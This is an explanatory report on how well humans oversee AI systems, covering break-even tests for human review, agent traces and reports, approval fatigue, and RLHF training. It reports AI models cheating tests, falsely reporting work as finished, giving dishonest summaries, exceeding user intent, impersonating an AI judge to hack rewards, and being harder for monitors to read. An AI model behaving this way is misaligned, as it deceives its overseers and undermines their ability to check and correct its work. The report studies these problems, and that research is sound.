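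The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues suits the test better because it recorded radiologists' final ratings. The machine's suggestions were right in 28 of the 40 test cases, or 70 per cent.

| Radiologists | *g* | *h* | Threshold | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 0.198 | 0.203 | 0.49 | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 0.248 | 0.187 | 0.57 | 64% |
| Very experienced | 0.455 | 0.177 | 0.72 | 71% |

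Only the very experienced radiologists did better than they would have by always accepting the machine's suggestion, and by about one percentage point. If the suggestions were right 90 per cent of the time, the same rates would bring accuracy down to about 79 per cent. This scoring is harsh because it counts a rating one category away from the reference as wrong, even when the difference would not change the patient's care.

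The MASAI screening trial cannot settle whether radiologists improve on the software, because no group of women had their mammograms read by software alone.

### A hundred and six experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed differences in standard deviations so that it could combine accuracy, error and quality scores.

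| Performance of people and AI together | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The last row directly compares people's decisions with simply accepting the machine's answer, and the people did worse by half a standard deviation. The first row shows why an organisation might never notice this. A hospital that compares its doctors' performance before and after buying a tool will usually see an improvement, but it won't see how well the tool would have done alone.

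Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with an experiment that used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was 73 per cent accurate on each. People who spotted fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which is below the AI's own accuracy. People who classified bird images were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. The formula implies that the bird classifiers must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's errors, and that the hotel-review judges must have changed at least 5 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the machine, though they did not test this.

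Results varied considerably around the average. Losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose among fixed options. In tasks such as writing, people and machines together did slightly better than either alone, but the gain was not statistically significant. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that the experiments from 2022 and 2023, taken separately, showed no overall effect in either direction.

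Most participants also had little chance to learn how far to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reports that only ten of the 74 papers behind the analysis included conditions in which people learned the right answers. When participants received explanations without this feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31 standard deviations. When they received both, the combination did better by 0.30, although the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the experiments varied feedback while holding the task constant, so the difference may come from the tasks. Feedback is still a sensible idea, because a reviewer who never learns how her cases turned out cannot estimate her own *g* and *h*.

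### Why a better machine is harder to check

The calculations so far held *g* fixed while *p* changed, but *g* may well fall as *p* rises, partly because developers tend to remove the obvious errors first. Dong's experts caught 55 per cent of planted errors that were four points off, 41 per cent of those three points off and 29 per cent of those two points off. If only the smallest errors remained, the threshold in the first example would drop from 0.81 to 0.74 while the machine's accuracy rose.

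The remaining errors are also rarer, and *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research in which human inspectors disproportionately missed rare targets. Physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors in an experiment cited by *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). If *g* is 0.3 and the machine is right 90 per cent of the time, review improves on the machine's answers only if the reviewer spoils fewer than one right answer in 30.

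Even a perfectly rational reviewer would catch a smaller share of errors as the machine improved. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error that is present, after *V* minutes, is 1 − e^(−*V*/*k*), where *k* is the average time needed to find one. If a missed error costs *c* minutes later on and a repair costs *r* minutes now, checking is worthwhile only when the machine's error rate is above *k*/(*c* − *r*). In Lijo's example, *k* is 5 minutes, *r* is 10 and *c* is 600, so the cut-off is about 0.85 per cent. The model then implies the following behaviour:

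| Machine's error rate | Best checking time | Share of errors caught | Error rate after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

This reviewer knows the machine's error rate exactly and correctly judges whether each minute of checking is worthwhile. As the machine improves, she catches fewer errors because looking for them is worth less. Until the error rate drops below the cut-off, a better machine saves her time but leaves just as many errors in the finished work.

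In this model, trusting the machine too much does more harm than trusting it too little. If the machine errs more than about 8.5 per cent of the time and the reviewer thinks it errs a tenth as often as it does, she saves about 12 minutes per task but misses so many more errors that the total rises by 33.5 minutes. Being ten times too suspicious adds only 7 minutes. Lijo tested the model on AI reviewers, not people. The model also leaves out spoiled answers, so its advice to err towards suspicion holds only where *h* is small.

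### What vigilance costs an employer

Lijo's reviewer considers the full harm of a missed error, but in most workplaces that harm falls on an employer, a customer or a patient. Suppose an employer pays a bonus for each correct final answer, and a careful check takes $2 worth of the reviewer's effort and corrects half of the machine's errors. If the machine errs 10 per cent of the time, checking raises her chance of the bonus by 5 percentage points, so the bonus must exceed $40 to make checking worthwhile. At an error rate of 1 per cent, it must exceed $400, and at 0.1 per cent, $4,000.

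Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the "human-AI contracting paradox". According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, it can lead a rational manager to delay adopting a better system, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. Bastani and Cachon's work also suggests that machines with predictable weaknesses are easier to oversee than machines that fail at random, because the reviewer knows where to look.

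Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. When pay rises linearly with accuracy, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to one over the error rate. Under more elaborate schemes that reward only accuracy, the required pay still grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. Random spot checks also fail when errors are rare, because the inspector will nearly always find a right answer whether or not the reviewer looked at it. They propose planting known errors and paying a bonus for catching them, so that the reward for checking depends on how many errors the employer plants.

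These proofs assume that reviewers care only about pay and effort. Most radiologists also take pride in their work, but even a conscientious doctor has to decide which of her patients needs the next ten minutes. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports an experiment in which bonuses aimed at the cases where human judgment added most improved joint performance. The bonuses also increased cognitive load, and participants completed fewer tasks.

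### Errors that matter more than others

The break-even test counts all mistakes equally, and few workplaces would. Suppose that repairing an error is worth *b* times as much as avoiding a spoiled answer. The threshold becomes:

*p* < *bg* / (*bg* + *h*)

If a missed brain bleed is ten times as bad as an unnecessary second scan, the reviewer in the first example is worth having until the machine is right about 98 per cent of the time. When the machine is right 90 per cent of the time, her review lowers overall accuracy, but a hospital should still want her. For this calculation, *g* must be the rate at which she catches bleeds the machine missed, and *h* the rate at which she orders unnecessary scans.

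An experiment with 40 cases cannot show how a reviewer would handle a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10,000, and preventing one such failure could justify many answers that review makes worse. This is a serious argument for keeping a human reviewer, but it holds only if the reviewer would recognise the failure, and inspectors tend to miss rare errors. An organisation that relies on this argument ought to test its reviewers on simulated catastrophes.

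Accountability, which accuracy does not measure, can also justify human review. A loan applicant may be entitled to a decision from someone who can hear her objections and answer for the result, even if the machine alone would be right slightly more often. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, notes that the bank employees in the SCHUFA case systematically relied on the score. A reviewer who only signs off on the score provides little of that accountability. Barot adds that when an organisation attributes responsibility for a decision to the algorithm, departing from its advice can seem risky to the reviewer, which would lower *g*.

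### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

A machine that is right 90 per cent of the time overall may be right 99 per cent of the time on some cases and 60 per cent on others. If the machine can distinguish the two groups, a designer can apply the test to each separately and send only the second group to the reviewer.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tried this with members of the public who judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers adjusted its estimates to match how often such statements really were true. When the AI put the probability at 50 per cent, people were right about 62 per cent of the time, much better than a coin toss. When it put the probability below 33 or above 69 per cent, they did worse than if they had simply accepted its answer.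 The researchers then compared several ways of dividing the work:

| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% |
| People, who saw the AI's estimate for every statement | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI where confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI where confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

Having people review every case was worse than simply accepting the AI's answer, but having them decide only the doubtful cases was better. Showing them the AI's estimate in those cases made no significant difference.

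The participants' main failing was that they overruled the machine too often, the opposite of automation bias. Agarwal and colleagues traced this mostly to participants' overconfidence in what they had found out for themselves. As the incentive theory predicts, people also spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was undecided, but the measured harm from this reduced effort was small. This is some evidence that *g* doesn't always collapse when people work less hard, at least on tasks that take under a minute.

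Agarwal and colleagues also estimated results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, with internet access. People would still do better than it on 13.9 per cent of statements, but by so little that the overall gain would be negligible.

Dividing the work within a case may also help. In *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026), AI ratings combined with human judgments on two or three well-chosen aspects out of ten predicted the final assessment nearly as well as human judgments on all ten. Both approaches depend on knowing where the machine is weak, because a wrong answer given with high confidence would never reach the reviewer.

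### What the reviewer knows and the machine does not

A common reply to such figures is that people add most where they know something the machine does not. Suppose software reads head scans from 1,000 patients, 100 of whom were recently injected with contrast dye, which can look like blood. The software has only the images. It is right for 40 of those 100 patients and for 855 of the other 900, or 89.5 per cent overall. A radiologist who knows about the injections gets 90 of the 100 right and accepts the software's answer for the rest, which raises accuracy to 94.5 per cent. If she reviewed all 1,000 scans with the rates from the first example, accuracy would fall to about 85 per cent.

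To do this, she only has to know about the dye and recognise when it matters, which takes no special talent for spotting software errors. Field evidence from child protection fits this account. In the experiment reported in *Better Together?* (2025), the agency gave its algorithm families' histories but no explicit information about current concerns, which only the workers could see. The researchers think this difference may have helped the workers and the algorithm do well together, although they did not test it separately.

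Reviewers who see the same evidence as the machine have less to add, and they can mistake its agreement for independent confirmation. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of radiologists who performed about the same with an AI tool as without it, even though the tool alone outperformed roughly three-quarters of them. The radiologists gave the tool too little weight relative to their own judgment, and they did not account for how much of the same information both judgments relied on. Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, argues that a slightly weaker AI trained on information the radiologist lacks could sometimes produce a better team.

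Private knowledge is valuable only if the reviewer uses it at the right moments, which people don't reliably do. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a paper on college advising, cites research by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people relied too much on an algorithm when their own insight was worth more, and too little when it was worth less. Recchia and colleagues argue that knowledge the models lacked probably contributed to the gains in earlier oversight experiments, and that this advantage diminishes as models become more capable. Reviewers are most likely to lose the advantage when it rests on broad factual knowledge. They are less likely to lose it when it rests on something like what a patient told her doctor that morning, at least until that information is entered in the record.

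## Reviewing AI agents through their own reports

A reviewer adds most when she has information the machine lacks, but an AI agent usually has more information than its reviewer. The agent did the work, perhaps over several hours while she was busy elsewhere, and she learns what happened mainly from text it wrote.

### What a trace contains

Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that browses the web and runs code for its user, produces a typical trace. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that used the system to examine how people check an agent's work. The user first sees a plan. As the agent carries it out, the screen fills with descriptions of each action, summaries of groups of actions and browser screenshots. The user then sees a final answer and a summary of how the agent reached it.

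Of these, only the screenshots are raw data. The agent under review wrote the plan, the descriptions, the summaries and the answer, whereas a head scan or a pressure gauge in a power plant shows the same thing whatever the software concludes. If the agent misreads a price, the summary and the final answer will probably repeat the mistake, so their agreement doesn't confirm the price. Even the screenshots show only the pages that the agent opened.

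Software developers can at least read the code an agent has changed, but the quantity makes this difficult. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting coding agents. At 400 lines an hour, reading 15,000 lines would take a full working week.

### A missing ticket price

In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology firm, all familiar with agents, gave Magentic-UI three tasks at once. It had to put a pizza in an online cart, collect all the tuna appetisers from a recipe site, and work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits. The participants could edit the plan or take over the browser at any time.

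Of the completed attempts, one of nine at the pizza task ended with a wrong result, as did five of ten at the recipe task and ten of twelve at the aquarium task. The most common problem in the aquarium task, occurring in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six users noticed, but none of the three ended up with the right figure. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. One happened to be watching at the right moment, and Magentic-UI had prompted the other.

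The failed pizza order is a smaller mistake but a clearer example. The user had added garlic puffs and fries, and the log listed three items as added to the cart. The user believed the log, although the cart in the browser held only two.

These failure rates don't measure how reliable agents are in general, because the researchers chose tasks that sometimes caused errors. But people who could inspect everything still missed errors that changed the answer. One participant noticed that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

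### Reasonable steps, wrong answers

A shorter trace might be easier to check, so in their second study Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people three kinds of summary of finished tasks. Eight of the 12 had also taken part in the first study. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a "citation" summary explained the answer in prose with links to screenshots, and a "specification" listed what a correct answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. The full trace was always available beside the summary.

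| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The first column is based on about 23 judgments for each design, so the flowchart and the specification differ by six judgments. Each design also had its own tasks, which may not have been equally hard. For some tasks, the researchers accepted "insufficient information" as a correct judgment.

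When participants accepted a wrong answer, half of them said they did so because the process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct".

Sensible steps are weak evidence that an answer is correct, because failed attempts often include them too. Looking up the prices, multiplying by four and subtracting is the right way to answer the aquarium question, but it gives the wrong result if one of the prices is a guess. Suppose the steps look reasonable in 95 per cent of successful attempts and 80 per cent of failed ones. A reviewer who starts from even odds and finds the steps reasonable should be only about 54 per cent sure that the answer is correct.

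A trace detailed enough to show the faulty step is too long for most people to read, but a shorter summary may omit that step. Participants liked the full trace least in general but ranked it first for checking an answer, narrowly ahead of the specification. Some found the specification disorienting because it separated the result from the process that produced it.

Reading an agent's report generally tests whether the account is plausible, and a plausible account can describe work that went wrong. Even a careful reviewer can catch only the errors that leave some sign in the report. If four of an agent's ten errors do, she will find at most four by reading it. To find the other six, she has to check something else, such as the cart or the aquarium's own price list.

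### Faster and more confident

For the third study, the researchers built an interface that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant screenshots and lines of the trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half of the answers were wrong.

The researchers reported the results as effect sizes, using Hedges' *g* (unrelated to the *g* used earlier for a reviewer's repair rate). This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary, with a small correction for small samples. When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took 271 seconds on average with the ordinary trace and 230 with the new interface. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the difference of −41 seconds gives an effect size of −0.67, or −0.65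 after the correction. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Outcome | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

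With 12 participants, all three estimates are very uncertain. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized harm to a large benefit, so we can't tell from this study whether the interface makes people more accurate. The interval for time includes zero, and the time saving across all the tasks was smaller (−0.29). The interval for confidence narrowly excludes zero. For time and confidence, the researchers also compared groups of judgments that they formed after seeing the participants' answers, and each group could include several judgments from the same person.

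The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. With the new interface, accuracy rose by two judgments out of 48, entirely because participants rejected fewer right answers. In this sample, the new interface did not help participants detect errors, and those who missed errors became more confident.

One possible reason is that the interface put a green tick beside each requirement the agent had reported as met. The researchers prepared the ticks by hand, following the agent's account even where it was false. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the ticks may have raised confidence, but they did not test this. They also note that many participants redid the task in the browser, which may have reduced the difference between the two interfaces. Several said they would not do this in everyday life.

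### The plan as a substitute for the work

Some professional developers review an agent's work without reading all of it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Most of the developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. When reviewing the results, several treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. One, who said "I don't care what it does in between," checked only the plan and the outcome.

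Reading a plan is much quicker than reading code, and developers who help write the plan know it well. But an agent writes its plan before it runs into the problems that make it deviate. "Find the youth price" is a reasonable line in a plan, and it doesn't change when the agent fails to find the price and makes one up. Another developer in the same study described agents that made an important technical decision in one part of a project, then forgot it hours later and made a different one. A developer quoted in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) similarly called agents "great at executing, but pretty bad at preserving product direction over time". Developers in that study kept the plan in view throughout the work instead of relying on the agent to remember it.

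Dhanorkar and colleagues describe three other shortcuts. Developers took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the agent's summaries for anything odd, and trusted the agent when the technology was unfamiliar. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that "they looked legit".

Relying on tests is the best of these shortcuts because a test runs the code, so its result doesn't depend on the agent's description. But it works only if the agent hasn't interfered with the tests. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time on impossible coding tasks, according to Anthropic figures cited in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI-written safety research. One interviewed developer would have been happy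 never to look at the code again, but only if people reviewed the tests and took full responsibility for them.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to having more work than anyone could check completely. That seems fair, particularly as these developers mostly gave agents small tasks, and some still read every line of code that other systems depended on. The interviews can't show how many errors the developers missed by taking shortcuts. Agents now take on much longer tasks than they did in mid-2025, so they have more chances to depart from the plan.

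### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file. After enough requests, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time.

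Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Careful users would also approve 97 per cent if that many were harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans they are shown, so they do push back when they have something to judge. However, they may reject a plan because they want a different feature rather than because they have spotted a mistake.

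An experiment by the company gives more direct evidence. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

These testers had less reason to be careful than developers at work, because the test environment contained none of their own code. The decline over a session may also overstate the effect of fatigue. Unless the company randomised when the dangerous command appeared, testers who saw it after answering 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

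An automated classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share of blocked commands by about half a percentage point. Anthropic used these results to justify making the classifier the default in place of manual approval, so it was arguing for its own product. The comparison also covered only dangerous commands, leaving out how often people and the classifier block safe ones. The company still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

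Besides fatigue, approval can fail because prompts give users too little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most prompts in commercial products show a single line of raw command without explaining what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had not given them enough information (a few reports involved both). A request to run "python3 setup.py", for instance, looks routine but authorises whatever code is inside that script, which even a well-rested user couldn't judge from the prompt.

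The people who answer these prompts are also poorly placed to be strict. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent's user has to supervise it while pursuing her own goal. Each refusal delays the work she wants done.

### Work reported as finished

This matters more because agents' reports are often unreliable. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents against records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports, or 37 per cent.

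They also studied 339 such claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong. About 69 per cent overstated what the work had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong repository. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check that belonged to the previous version. The tests and the health check were both real, so a reviewer who checked only whether they had passed would have found nothing wrong.

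Skimming is a poor way to catch such errors, because most of a faulty report may be true. The reports contained nearly six checkable claims on average. If one of six is false and the reviewer checks two at random, she finds the false one a third of the time.

Yang and colleagues do not present 37 per cent as a general rate for coding agents. The sessions came from public projects whose developers had agreed to share their logs, and the researchers left some claims unresolved for lack of evidence. Claims that users caught and agents admitted may also differ from those that nobody noticed.

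AI companies have published narrower measurements of their own models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, says that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29 per cent of samples, as cited by Bowkis and colleagues. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 puts the rate of dishonest summaries of code at 4.6 per cent, compared with 65.2 per cent for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Digital Applied (2026). OpenAI also looked for conduct that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as inventing research results or uploading sensitive data without permission. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that OpenAI found such conduct in about one in 400 of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol.

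| Source of the figure | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, several coding agents | Any false or unsupported claim in a report on real work | 37% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Falsely claiming to have finished an impossible task | 29% |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | A dishonest summary of code | 4.6% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | Seriously objectionable conduct of any kind in real work | 0.25% |

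These rates differ so much mainly because they measure different things. An honest agent cannot report success on an impossible task, so such tasks invite false reports far more than ordinary work does. The figure from Yang and colleagues includes slips as minor as a miscounted to-do list, while the last row counts only serious misconduct, much of which does not involve reports.

Honesty has not improved steadily from one model to the next. Anthropic's figure fell sharply between the two models it compared, but the rate for GPT-5.5 was 29 per cent, up from 7 per cent for GPT-5.4. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended, but that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. A user who has learned how far to trust one version therefore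 has to reassess the next.

### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

A reviewer can check an agent's claim about finished work against the files, the logs or the shopping cart. She has no such record for a claim about why the agent did something. Suppose an agent deletes a file and explains that nothing was using it. She can check that the file was unused, but not that this was why the agent deleted it. If something else led to the deletion, even a good explanation won't help her much in predicting which files the agent will delete next.

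Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer or action. They can test this by changing something that influences a model and checking whether its explanation mentions the change. In a 2023 experiment cited by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always the first option. The models then chose the first option more often on new questions, but their explanations gave other reasons and almost never mentioned the pattern.

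That experiment used much older models, and it tested answers to questions, not the actions of agents. Mitchell and colleagues warn that agents' reasoning may not reflect what drove their actions, but they don't say how often this happens. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent was wrong about its own reasons roughly 10 per cent of the time and sounded very confident when it was. That is one person's impression, and the developer could have noticed only the cases in which the explanation visibly didn't fit what the agent had done. The measurements of misreported work don't show how often agents misstate their reasons, because an agent can describe its actions accurately and still give the wrong reason for them.

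Companies also use automated monitors that look for misbehaviour in what a model writes and does. OpenAI reports that "monitorability", roughly how easily a monitor can detect such behaviour, is lower for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes the drop in flags between the two models harder to interpret. Astra may well have misbehaved less often, but some of the drop could have come from the monitor missing more misbehaviour.

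## Judging AI systems in training and safety evaluation

Developers train AI models to produce what human raters approve, so a rater's mistake in accepting an agent's false report helps to shape the next model, while a user who makes the same mistake ends up with one bad piece of work. Before release, staff also read test results and decide whether the model is safe. At both stages, the reviewer may be relying on a model's interpretation.

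### How training keeps the errors that reviewers miss

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict those ratings, then adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. In a newer variant, an AI judge supplies the ratings. Either way, training rewards answers that look correct to the rater, even when the rater is mistaken.

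This can cause trouble even if the model has no tendency to deceive. Suppose a model makes 20 errors in every 100 answers. Ten are obvious, and raters catch 90 per cent of those. The other ten are subtle, and raters catch 20 per cent of those, so they catch 11 of the 20 overall. If training removes the same percentage of each kind as raters catch, one obvious error and eight subtle ones remain. The model now makes fewer than half as many errors, but raters catch only 28 per cent of them, down from 55 per cent. Training could also turn obvious errors into subtle ones, because a model that can't find the right answer may still learn to argue well for a wrong one.

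*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this second effect by comparing small models before and after RLHF. In a reading task, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Reviewers could read the passage and had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. In a programming task, they had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it.

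| Task and source of the training reward | Change in reviewers' approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, from ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, from general chatbot ratings | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, from two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. Reviewers kept up their effort, using the full three minutes on the reading task and spending slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on those from the untrained one. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which alerted reviewers. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its programs were harder to read, so reviewers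 relied more on tests, and some wrong programs passed every test a reviewer wrote.

These results now look much weaker than they did in 2024. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and highly prone to this kind of exploitation. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. The experiment by Wen and colleagues therefore usefully illustrates the mechanism, but its figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect.

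Later tests support the general concern. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80 per cent, while misleading language became more common. On a test of political neutrality, vague "weasel words" rose by about 9.8 per cent. Paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, rose by about 4 per cent. These changes are modest, but a developer who tracked only satisfaction would have missed them.

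*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models rewarded only for how far they shifted someone's beliefs. Their misaligned behaviour, including fabrication, increased substantially. When researchers combined explicit guidance on strategy, a stronger starting model and a reward that took alignment into account, models became both better behaved and more persuasive, so misleading people was not the only way to earn the reward.

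The clearest demonstration comes from mathematics, where researchers can compare an AI judge's approval with the correct answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to satisfy a smaller Gemini model acting as judge. The judge's approval kept rising after the answers had begun to get worse. Nearly a third of the way through training, about 90 per cent of the model's answers contained text impersonating the judge or another participant. The judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The experiment shows how far training can go in exploiting a rater's weaknesses, but not that human raters would fail in the same way, since a person would presumably notice the impersonation.

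### Reviewing a model that is right three times in four

Better ratings would weaken the loop, but raters increasingly have to judge answers they could not have produced. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people judge AI systems that know or can do more than they do. In an encouraging early result, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked to a chatbot answered difficult questions better than the chatbot alone or people without it (*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, 2022).

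Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This suggests that many of the gains came from a simple strategy of giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. The pattern doesn't prove this, because people probably had longer conversations about harder questions. The strategy also doesn't explain the gains on the other task, which tested reading comprehension. But if it explains the factual results, those results are not evidence that people could tell when the model was wrong.

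Recchia and colleagues then chose subjects that few participants would know: contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, talked to a chatbot and answered again. The chatbot's initial answer was right on three of each person's four questions, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

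Talking to the chatbot raised people's accuracy from about 55 to 71 per cent, but they would have scored 75 per cent by accepting the model's initial answers. They corrected 72 of the 192 wrong answers, but the scores imply that they also abandoned roughly 18 per cent of the right ones, which outweighed the corrections. In 20 of the 72 corrections, the chatbot itself argued for the right answer during the conversation, so those corrections were not really people's own.

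In another 40, people caught the chatbot contradicting itself or worked out the answer from its replies to different questions. This skill is valuable, but it depends on the model being inconsistent. As models get better at giving consistent answers, reviewers will find fewer contradictions, even when the answers are wrong.

Half the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both answers. Their overall accuracy was 73 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the others, which was not a significant improvement. However, they were more accurate than the others on the questions the model had got wrong. Reading both arguments made people move less towards the model's answer, which would help most when that answer was wrong. The comparison was exploratory and needs repeating, but it is the most promising result in the two studies.

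The second study gave people more time and access to the internet. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, again right 75 per cent of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. One group also received questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research. This group was right 73 per cent of the time and the other group 74 per cent. Both groups did slightly worse than if they had accepted every answer. Their research took about 1,700 hours in total, if everyone used the full 20 minutes.

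After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose less than when it was right. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people found support for some of the answer's claims and took it as support for the conclusion. For example, a wrong answer about contract law may state several rules correctly but misapply one. Someone who looks up those rules will find them stated correctly, and may feel surer of the whole answer without having checked how the rules were applied.

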